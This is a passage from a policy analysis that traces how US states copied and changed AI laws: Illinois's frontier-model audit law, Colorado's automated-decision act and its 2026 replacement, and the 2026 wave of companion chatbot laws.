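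Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits start. One reason for the gap is that the duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028 in Illinois, so an auditor would have no Illinois framework to check before then. Another is the supply of auditors, as MultiState points out that the 2028 start allows about a year and a half to build up expertise. California's committee would have allowed far more time, but companies can practice in the meantime on the frameworks that California already requires.

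### What else Illinois copied and changed

SB 315 combines the California and New York texts. Its framework requirement uses California's weaker wording ("approaches") instead of New York's. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the maximum fines match New York's. Like California, Illinois protects whistleblowers who work on safety risks, and it lets them use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. SB 315 also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

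Illinois's section on ownership filings and fees matches New York's almost word for word, including the undefined term "large frontier model", but requires companies to renew the filing every year instead of every two. SB 315 also has a cross-reference error of its own. It exempts reports by whistleblowers from public records requests but cites section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. The error was in the 19 May amendment and remained through two more amendments and votes in both chambers. The legislature is well staffed, but it had only 16 days between the first amendment and the final vote.

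The law also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models, which it declares "an exclusive power and function of the State". The text mentions only frontier models, so Chicago could probably still restrict its own police department's use of facial recognition, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the provision as a ban on local regulation of AI. California's law also overrides local rules, while New York's doesn't address them.

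Another change in Illinois could help audits spread. All three states let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In New York that option covers only incident reporting, whereas in Illinois it can cover the whole law. But Illinois accepts a federal standard only if the standard requires outside audits at least as strict as its own, so a company couldn't use this option to avoid an outside audit.

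### Why it passed in Illinois

The audit requirement survived in Illinois because the most likely opponents either supported the bill or got changes that satisfied them. Near-unanimous support is only part of the explanation. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0, and the Assembly committee then added an audit requirement with no votes against, but the requirement was still dropped.

Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the May amendments drew on requests from the state emergency agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, but doesn't specify who requested which change. The audit requirement was already in the bill, so it didn't come from Anthropic's requests for those amendments, although Anthropic may have encouraged it earlier. In a statement to the Daily Herald after the House vote, Anthropic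 praised the bill's "enforceable accountability".

The amendments also won Republican support. Curran became a chief co-sponsor on 27 May, two weeks after he complained about the neighbor. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted no.

OpenAI's change of position was the bigger surprise. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the company's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. His claim is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main feature and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April. By late May OpenAI was endorsing SB 315, and on the day the House voted, the company released a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states.

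OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) explains that until Congress passes a federal standard, states can create a national one in practice by passing laws that "mirror one another". Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, so avoiding them would be costly for a developer.

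Lehane lists independent audits among the core elements that California, New York and Illinois agree on, though only Illinois requires them. This may be a mistake or an attempt to make audits part of the standard. Either way, OpenAI had supported a liability shield in April and was recommending mandatory audits to other states in July. Lehane also warns against "policy creep" and says states should not conduct highly technical reviews themselves. OpenAI wants states to require little more than a yearly check of whether a company follows its own framework.

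Both companies also had practical reasons to accept the audit requirement. They can easily afford an audit, and the requirement applies to competitors that publish less and doesn't let anyone block a release. Pritzker's position mattered too, because governors had been the main obstacle to stricter provisions in California and New York. He signed SB 315 as passed and said Congress should pass something similar.

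Three trade groups opposed the Illinois bill: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. Their opposition carried less weight because two of the best-known companies the bill would regulate testified in favor of it.

### Copied or coordinated?

Illinois clearly copied the text, because two drafters working separately would not both forget to define "large frontier model" in the same sentence. It is harder to tell whether anyone planned for the three laws to match.

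Some evidence of planning comes from companies and advocates. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could lead "in advancing aligned frameworks". Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that the audit requirement broke a principle "we set out at the very beginning", namely that three states would follow the same framework. The Secure AI Project, which helped shape SB 315, was an official sponsor of SB 53. That might also explain why Illinois and Michigan use the same phrase about auditors' expertise.

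The evidence is weaker for legislators. New York's sponsors can't have planned from the start to match California, since they passed a different bill and resisted when Hochul wanted to replace it. Edly-Allen's bill openly follows the other two, but any legislator can model a bill on a published statute. Most likely, Hochul imposed most of California's law on New York, and companies and advocates then encouraged Illinois to follow.

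Emails and unpublished drafts would be better evidence of coordination. If an Illinois draft contained New York's wording before New York published it, somebody must have passed it on. The case for coordination would also be stronger if legislators in several states had agreed on a text before any of them introduced it. Matching start dates, such as 1 January 2027 in both New York and Illinois, are weak evidence because laws often take effect at the new year.

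### Objections to the audit

Trade groups argue that the requirement is premature because AI safety has no certified auditors and no agreed methods or standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an association of technology executives, said it would leave private firms to make "highly subjective determinations". The law makes this worse by requiring auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without specifying whose. Unlike financial auditors, frontier AI auditors have no professional bodies that write such standards.

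The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors. It also points out that checking whether a company follows its own framework is easier than judging whether a model is safe. This is a good answer to most of the objection, because an auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test without settling which tests are best. The state emergency agency should still publish guidance on what an adequate audit includes, as the Center suggests, because otherwise two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

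Kudon called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, but a company like that wouldn't need an audit because it doesn't have $500 million in revenue. He has a better point about the law's other duties. Some of them apply to frontier developers of any size, and he warned that smaller companies that build on somebody else's model might count as frontier developers. A clause in the 19 May amendment was meant to settle who is responsible for a modified model, but the version the Senate passed two days later left it out.

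Critics who want stronger rules worry that a company can pass the audit and still be dangerous. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, gave the example of a company that does everything it promised and still releases a risky model. Promises can also be too vague to break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU center quotes from one framework. Audits may encourage such wording, since a company that promises less has fewer ways to fail. HB 3506 and Michigan's bill would have partly addressed this by requiring auditors to publicly identify unclear passages. SB 315 dropped that requirement, though it would have burdened companies little.

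The company also chooses and pays its auditor. The rules on financial interests and payment prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

### Other states' frontier bills

Michigan's bill has made little progress. LegiPlex's *House Bill 4668* shows that one committee approved it on 11 September 2025 and that the House sent it to another a week later. LegiList's *HB 4668* listed it as still in committee in March 2026. The bill will die if it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends in December. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argued that the audits and protocols would drive AI development out of the state. But the bill defines a large developer by its spending on computing, not its location, so moving to Ohio would not by itself exempt a company.

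Massachusetts' S. 2630 had not become law by July 2026 either. That month, Lehane and Crowell & Moring each counted only three states with frontier AI laws.

Minnesota's HF 4532 borrows text from a version of RAISE that New York has replaced. According to the bill tracker track.mn, its key terms include "critical harm", "safety incident" and "unreasonable risk of critical harm", all of which come from that version. The bill would also let people harmed by AI sue for damages, which none of the three enacted laws allows. The tracker lists only one version of the bill, which suggests that the legislature never amended it.

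## Tracing the Colorado law on automated decisions

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in several states introduced bills based on a broad template for automated decision systems. Only Colorado enacted one, and it replaced the law before companies had to comply with it.

The template for Colorado's law came from an earlier Connecticut bill, James Maroney's SB 2, which died in the Connecticut house in 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado's SB 24-205 mirrored SB 2, according to Hall & Evans' *2024 Session of the Colorado General Assembly*. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado sponsor, belonged to Maroney's working group of legislators, which is probably how the text reached Colorado.

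Colorado's legislature passed its bill on automated decisions in four weeks. The bill's history begins on 10 April 2024 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The Senate passed it 23–11 on 3 May and the House 41–22 on 8 May. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, with a letter stating his reservations.

Legislators made large changes to the bill in those weeks. They removed the introduced bill's requirements that developers of general-purpose models summarize their training content and that AI-generated content be marked. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) counted a system as discriminatory if it "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, but the final version required that using the system result in such treatment.

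### What the template required

As amended by both chambers, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) divides companies into developers, which build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, which use one, such as an employer that buys hiring software. A system is "high-risk" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", one that significantly affects someone's access to things like a job, a loan, housing or health care.

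Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which the act defined as unlawful treatment or impact based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics. If a company met the act's more specific duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act, proved otherwise.

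Deployers' main specific duty was a yearly impact assessment. An employer would have had to record what its hiring software was for, what data it used, how well it performed, what risks of discrimination it posed and what the employer had done about them. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Moves to Replace AI Law's Bias Audit Requirements With Transparency Framework* lists bias audits as a separate requirement, but the closest duty in the act is a yearly review of whether the software is causing discrimination. The employer could do this review itself, and the act specified no statistical test. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the assessments, though they still had to tell people that they used AI.

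### When software counts as influencing a decision

The bills differed most in how much the software had to influence a decision before these duties applied. Connecticut's SB 2, as introduced, used wording close to Workday's template, which covered only software that its maker had developed and marketed to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Colorado used "substantial factor", which it defined as an AI output that "assists in making" a decision and is "capable of altering the outcome".

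Virginia's HB 2094, sponsored by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, kept Colorado's term "substantial factor" but changed its meaning. In the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), an AI system's output is a substantial factor only if it is the "principal basis" for a decision. That means nobody reviewed the decision, or no human gave it "meaningful consideration".

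In the earlier example, an employer's software ranks 500 applications for a recruiter, who reads the top 20 and interviews five people. The software ranks one rejected applicant 300th, so the recruiter never sees the application. It ranks another 12th, and the recruiter reads that application with the score beside it, then rejects the applicant.

| Test | Ranked 300th, never read | Ranked 12th, read and rejected |
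| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut SB 2 as introduced, "controlling factor" | Only if the maker designed and marketed the software to control decisions | Same |
| Colorado 2024, "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| Virginia 2025, "substantial factor" meaning "principal basis" | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter gave it real thought |
| Colorado 2026, "materially influence" | Covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |

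The last row is from Colorado's replacement law, under which the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome. The 2024 law required only that the output could affect it.

Virginia's definition of "consumer" might have excluded both applicants anyway. It leaves out anyone acting in an "employment context", as does Virginia's consumer privacy law. Yet the bill's list of consequential decisions includes "access to employment", so a court would have had to decide whether a job applicant is a consumer. Colorado's 2024 act avoided the problem by defining a consumer as any Colorado resident.

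Much of the rest of Virginia's text matches Colorado's. Colorado excluded 18 technologies, including anti-fraud tools, web hosting and some chatbots. Virginia listed all 18 in the same order and added only autonomous vehicles. But Colorado's exclusions did not apply if the technology made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. Virginia left out that condition, so a spreadsheet's AI feature would have been exempt even if it scored job applicants.

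The copying also left a nonsensical definition in Virginia's bill, which describes a substantial factor as one that "uses the principal basis for making a consequential decision", where Colorado's has "assists in making". Somebody apparently replaced the words without rereading the sentence. The mistake was already in a Senate committee draft of 12 February 2025 (Virginia General Assembly, *House Bill No. 2094*, 2025), and both chambers passed the bill without correcting it.

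Colorado's final act can't have been Virginia's only source, because Virginia's bill also requires developers of some generative systems to make their synthetic content identifiable. Colorado had dropped a similar duty. Virginia's drafters may have used Connecticut's bill, an earlier Colorado version or a text from the working group.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy's bill history (2025). Davis Polk (2025) quotes his objection that the bill put "an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" and notes that the bill had no exemption for small businesses. Colorado's act had one, so Virginia's bill was harsher in this respect, despite its narrower test. An exemption might not have saved the bill, since Youngkin also thought its "rigid framework" would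 hold back the AI industry.

Business and privacy groups both objected to the bill despite its narrower test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for a veto on 19 February, almost three weeks before the bill reached the governor. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, as the title of its *Letter on H.B. 2094, Virginia High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* indicates.

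In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione sponsored a bill modeled on Colorado's law, then replaced it with one that dropped most of its requirements. HB 1709, filed in December 2024, would have required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. HB 149, which he filed in March 2025, imposes none of these duties on private companies. It bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under the law a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

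Suppose hiring software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, though nobody intended it to. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the employer to look for that risk. Texas's HB 149 leaves out this duty, which was the main purpose of the Colorado act, and the Texas attorney general would need evidence that someone intended the result.

Connecticut's legislature tried again in 2025 with the version of SB 2 that dealt mainly with transparency, but that failed too. A successor passed in 2026 as part of SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), so a search by title for bills descended from SB 2 would miss it. Lamont signed SB 5 in late May.

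The rules on automated decisions in Connecticut's SB 5 cover only employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that they require disclosure but not risk assessments, and that the law never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination". The duties apply to systems deployed from October 2027. According to Ogletree Deakins, employers must tell applicants and employees when software makes a decision about them or is a "substantial factor" in making one. Connecticut's law therefore keeps the phrase "substantial factor" without the duty of care that once accompanied it.

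The law does have some force against discrimination. Shipman & Goodwin's *AI Bill Passes General Assembly, Broad Workforce Bill Follows* explains that an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying it relied on software. But somebody first has to suspect discrimination and complain.

### How Colorado replaced its law

The 2024 act gave companies until 1 February 2026 to comply. Attempts to revise it failed in the 2025 regular session, so legislators moved the deadline to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, other businesses and consumer advocates. The group released a draft with unanimous support on 17 March 2026.

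Elon Musk's xAI sued in April to block the original act, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

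Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, far wider margins than in 2024. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The right-hand columns below are based on the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

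| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | No | Dropped |
| Risk management program and yearly impact assessment | Deployers, except many with under 50 employees | No | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No | Dropped |
| Notice that a company uses AI | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent posting or link is enough | Weakened |
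| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons and how the AI contributed | Description of the decision and of the AI's role | Weakened |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can override the decision | Kept, with a stricter definition but a new cost limit |
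| Time to fix a violation | No general right | Usually 60 days, until 2030 | Added |
| Fault in discrimination cases | Not divided | Divided between developer and deployer, and contracts can't shift it | Added |

The rule on fault could matter to job applicants because a software company can no longer sell a hiring tool under a contract that makes the employer pay for the software company's part in any discrimination. The 2026 act also states that developers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws if an employer used their tool as intended.

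Notice, correction and human review mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong. An applicant who learns that the software recorded the wrong degree can have it corrected, but one whom the software marked down for her age probably can't tell, because she sees only her own result. A human reviewer might reverse that decision while the software goes on marking down everyone else her age.

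Enforcement may be limited as well. The act provides $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the Department of Law needs the equivalent of 0.4 more full-time employees. By January 2027, the attorney general must also write rules on explanations, correction and human review.

### Did other states learn from Colorado?

Companies never had to comply with the 2024 act, so no state could have learned whether it reduced discrimination or what compliance cost. Legislators could learn only about its drafting and about what a legislature and its governor will accept. CBS News (2026), for example, quotes Rodriguez calling his own act "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

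The dates rule out some explanations:

- Virginia's drafters had added the "principal basis" test by 12 February 2025, before the Chamber's letter and well before Colorado's failed attempts at revision that spring. Polis had already expressed doubts in 2024, so they may have reacted to those.
- Capriglione filed his narrower Texas bill ten days before Youngkin's veto, so the veto can't have caused the change.
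- Colorado's working group released its draft before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but it didn't produce the draft's main features.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to worries about overregulation, citing federal pressure and a May 2026 European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act. Federal pressure may have influenced the rewrite, but the European agreement came after the working group had finished its draft.

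Lobbying took place, but its effect is harder to establish. A register in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the security company ADT and the ACLU of Colorado as "amending" the 2024 bill, though they may have wanted opposite amendments. In Virginia, the Chamber and Governor Youngkin both objected to the burden on small businesses. Lobbying may have persuaded Youngkin, but a pro-business governor could also have reached that view by himself.

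Economic competition is another possibility. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned the 2024 act would make firms avoid Colorado. A governor who believed this could reject a similar bill without studying Colorado's text.

Virginia's bill omitted Colorado's exemption for small employers, which suggests that its legislators did not learn carefully from Colorado. The exemption answered an obvious objection, so legislators who had examined the complaints about Colorado's law would have had good reason to keep it. Connecticut's 2026 law is more likely to reflect learning, since its drafters dropped both the assessments and the contested term "algorithmic discrimination". But two of their own bills had already failed, and a legislator who wanted to avoid a third defeat would have made the same cuts.

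Dated drafts with the comments that prompted each change would help distinguish between these explanations. Lobbying would be the best explanation if Virginia's "principal basis" test first appeared in a company's suggested amendment, and learning would be if it first appeared in a staff memo about problems with Colorado's wording. Without such records, the most reasonable conclusion is that states reacted to predicted costs and expected vetoes, and that the template failed politically before anyone could test it.

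### Were the original duties worth keeping?

The best reason to require impact assessments is that discrimination by software shows up in patterns, and only the companies involved have the data to find them. An employer that compares rejection rates for 10,000 applicants can find a problem that no single applicant could see. It can also test the software on past applications to find the problem before anyone is rejected. Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, still advises its clients to test for bias because discrimination is illegal whether or not Colorado requires the test. The 2024 duty would therefore have changed what employers do if they never check for bias, but would mostly have added paperwork for careful ones.

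The first objections to the duties are cost and uncertainty. Reasonable care is a familiar standard, but no court had applied it to hiring software, and a company could not be sure which risks were foreseeable. The Chamber argued that states should add new laws only for harms that existing laws don't address. This is a fair objection to banning discrimination twice, but existing bans usually don't require a company to check its own software for discrimination.

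A better objection is that the assessments might have found little. Companies would have assessed themselves, which is the conflict of interest critics saw in Workday's template. The attorney general could demand an assessment, but the public could not get it through a records request. Because compliance created a presumption of reasonable care, a company might have treated the assessment mainly as legal protection.

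These are reasons to improve the assessments rather than abolish them. Colorado could have kept them for large employers and lenders, specified which rejection rates to compare, and required companies to publish the results. It had already exempted many small firms, so the complaint about startups was weaker there than in Virginia. The working group instead chose to give individuals rights that cost companies less, and the consumer advocates in the group agreed. They may have preferred a weaker law that took effect to a stronger one that the legislature kept postponing and a court had reason to examine.

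## Tracing the laws on companion chatbots

Few states passed laws modeled on Colorado's law on automated decisions, but rules for companion chatbots spread quickly. Between January and July 2026, eleven states passed chatbot laws, including four Republican-controlled states and two with part-time legislatures. Several of these laws share whole clauses, so comparing them is a small test of whether legislatures with fewer staff copy more closely.

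Both parties wanted such laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year, 53 percent from Democrats and 46 percent from Republicans. Legislators also had less reason to fear federal retaliation, since the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

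### The lawsuits behind the bills

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. By early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum knew of 13 such lawsuits, most brought by parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to after talking to chatbots. It found that both the lawsuits and the bills object to designs that make users emotionally dependent and to weak or missing safety features. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the Florida attorney general's suit against OpenAI to give legislators more ideas about what to ban.

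Rogers (2026) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

Because legislatures in many states were reacting to the same lawsuits, similar aims are poor evidence of copying here, and the wording matters more.

### New York and California

New York passed its companion law in May 2025 as part of a much larger bill, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* reproduces. An operator, the company that offers the chatbot, must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). These duties are the same for adults and children.

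California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, was the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

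The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) calls the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group was its official sponsor. But Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California's AI companion bills* reports that lobbyists fought over SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, and that some hoped the result would become model legislation. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243. Newsday quotes his worry that AB 1064 "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots.

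SB 243 had itself lost a provision by then. In June 2025, Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) described a ban on using the chatbot to boost engagement, but the final law does not include it.

Utah, Maine and New Hampshire, which all have part-time legislatures, also passed chatbot laws in 2025 rather than simply waiting to copy these two states. Utah's law covered a different subject, chatbots for mental health.

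### The laws of 2026

The list below comes from Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and most of the reminder periods come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Several states allow a permanent label instead of the reminders.

| State | Law | Party in control | Legislature, by NCSL's groups | Reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
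| Colorado | HB 1263 | Democratic | Hybrid | Every 3 hours |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Democratic | Hybrid | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors |
| Georgia | SB 540 | Republican | Hybrid | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Democratic | Full-time | Hourly, minors only |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | Republican | Part-time | Every 3 hours, minors only |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Republican | Hybrid | Every 3 hours |
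| Nebraska | LB 525 | Republican (officially nonpartisan) | Hybrid | Every 3 hours, minors only |
| New York | S 9008C | Democratic | Full-time | Every 3 hours, under the 2025 law |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | Democratic | Hybrid | Every 3 hours, minors only |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | Democratic | Part-time | Every 3 hours |
| Washington | HB 2225 | Democratic | Hybrid | Every 3 hours, hourly for minors |

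Some of these laws clearly follow the first two. In February, *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) grouped Washington's bill with New York's law because of how the bill defined a companion chatbot, but the final law's definition is much closer to California's. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) shows that the final definition reuses California's phrase "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" but omits the requirement that the chatbot be capable of meeting a user's social needs.

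Washington also added rules that California's 2025 law lacked. A chatbot may not build a romantic bond with a minor or ask for gifts to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Rhode Island seems to have stayed closer to New York's short law. Its own law requires reminders for everyone and a crisis protocol that also covers threats of violence. The tracker lists none of the special rules for minors found in most other states.

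### A template with no named author

Idaho and Nebraska used a template that nobody has publicly claimed. Senator Eliot Bostar introduced the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) on 21 January, and much of the same text appeared two days later in the Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026). Idaho's bill followed in February, and Iowa and Arizona also had versions.

The Idaho, Nebraska and Arizona bills and the first version of Hawaii's share an odd phrase that identifies them as one family. To keep minors from mistaking the chatbot for a person, they require operators to prevent "statements that simulate romantic or sexual innuendos". Separate drafters are very unlikely to have all chosen this wording, because simulating an innuendo is the same as making one. Iowa's drafters changed the phrase to "a romantic interaction or a sexual innuendo".

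The template itself borrows from both earlier laws. New York's law refers users to crisis services "such as" the national 988 hotline, "a crisis text line, or other appropriate crisis services", and the template has nearly the same list. The rule against sexual images comes almost word for word from California. Other parts are in neither law:

- Operators can't give minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals" to keep them engaged.
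- They can't program the chatbot to claim that it provides professional mental health care.
- A company that only supplies the underlying model is not liable for another company's chatbot.

The first of these means that a limit on engagement, which California had dropped from SB 243, became law in two Republican-led states.

The best evidence about the template's origin concerns Google. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona and suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists a Google representative and two business groups among the supporters who testified, and no opponents. But Google's support doesn't show that it wrote the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, told Transformer that he had seen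 no model bill, but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Google didn't answer Transformer's questions.

Transformer describes the six bills as structurally similar to Oregon's law. Oregon passed that law in March, too late for it to have been the source for Nebraska or Hawaii. Oregon's drafters may have drawn on the same source as those states, or on an early draft.

The later amendments are also similar, probably because somebody was offering the same corrections in several states. Committees in both Idaho and Nebraska exempted customer-service bots, changed the definition of "operator" from a company that "develops and makes available" a chatbot to one that makes it available, and reworded the protection for model developers to mention a "third-party operator". Arizona's amended bill also uses the phrase "third-party operator", and its exemption for government agencies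 closely follows Nebraska's for businesses.

Advocacy groups with less industry-friendly aims did sign their templates. Winters, Williams and Bouffard wrote the template *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reusing wording from existing laws and bills where they could. More than 70 organizations endorsed the template, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, which argues that companies should be held responsible for a harmful chatbot as they would be for a charger that starts a fire.

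The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) goes further, with independent safety testing before release, a duty of care towards minors and a right for individuals to sue. It came out in July, after most legislatures had finished for the year.

### Four laws compared

The table compares California's law with the final texts from three states that started from the unsigned template: the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297, As Amended* (2026), the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) and the Hawaii Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001, C.D. 1* (2026).

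| Provision | California | Idaho | Nebraska | Hawaii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots covered | Able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation" | Same as Idaho | Designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
| Notice to adults | If a reasonable person would be misled | Same | Same | Same |
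| Notice to minors | At least every 3 hours, with advice to take a break | Permanent label, or at the start and every 3 hours | Same as Idaho | Permanent label, or at the start and hourly with advice to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | Prevent such content, refer users to help, publish the protocol, report yearly | Refer users with suicidal thoughts to help | Refer users to help for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Same as Nebraska, plus yearly reports |
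| When rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows or is reasonably certain | Same as Idaho | Same as Idaho |
| Unpredictable rewards for minors | No rule | Banned | Banned | Banned, along with outputs that discourage leaving |
| Can individuals sue? | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the four laws requires an age check. Georgia's bill did include age verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

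The crisis protocol became weaker as it spread. California requires a protocol to prevent a chatbot from discussing suicide methods with a suicidal user, even after it has given them a hotline number. The template expressly requires only the hotline referral. Arizona's legislators noticed the difference and added a duty to prevent statements that encourage suicide, but their bill did not become law.

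Transformer predicted that Bostar's chatbot bill in Nebraska would die in committee, but legislators put it into LB 525, a bill on farm data, which the governor signed on 14 April. The tracker lists the farm bill's sponsor, not Bostar, as the lead sponsor of the chatbot law.

Hawaii's legislators rewrote far more. *SB3001 HD3* (2026), the last House version, still regulated a "conversational artificial intelligence service". A committee of negotiators from the two chambers then replaced that term with "AI companion" and gave it New York's three-part definition. The reporting rule came from California, whose law requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting any chatbot response "about" suicidal thoughts, even though it elsewhere requires a response that offers help. Hawaii improved the rule by limiting it to responses "promoting" suicidal thoughts.

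### What the definitions catch and miss

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definition, broader than California's or New York's. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that these four states cover public chatbots even if nobody designed them as companions. The table applies the definitions to four kinds of product.

| Product | California | Hawaii | Idaho and Nebraska |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
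| Companion app that remembers users and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant app | Arguable | Probably not | Covered |
| Shop's customer-service bot | Not covered | Probably not | Not covered |
| Companion built into a social media app | Covered | Covered | Probably not |

It is unclear whether California's law covers general assistants, because it defines companion chatbots by what they can do rather than by their purpose. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that it may. Hawaii's definition excludes an assistant that never asks unprompted questions about feelings, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

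The gap in Idaho and Nebraska comes from an exemption for "a feature within another software application" or program "that is not a conversational AI service". (Nebraska spells out "artificial intelligence".) If the "that is not" clause describes the larger application rather than the feature, a chatbot inside a social media app is exempt. Snapchat's My AI, which Rogers says reached all of the app's users in 2023, might qualify.

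But if the phrase describes the feature, the definition is circular, because it excludes only features that it didn't already cover. The Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417*, as introduced, avoids this circularity by describing the product's purpose instead of repeating the defined term. It still doesn't make clear whether the purpose is the feature's or the larger application's.

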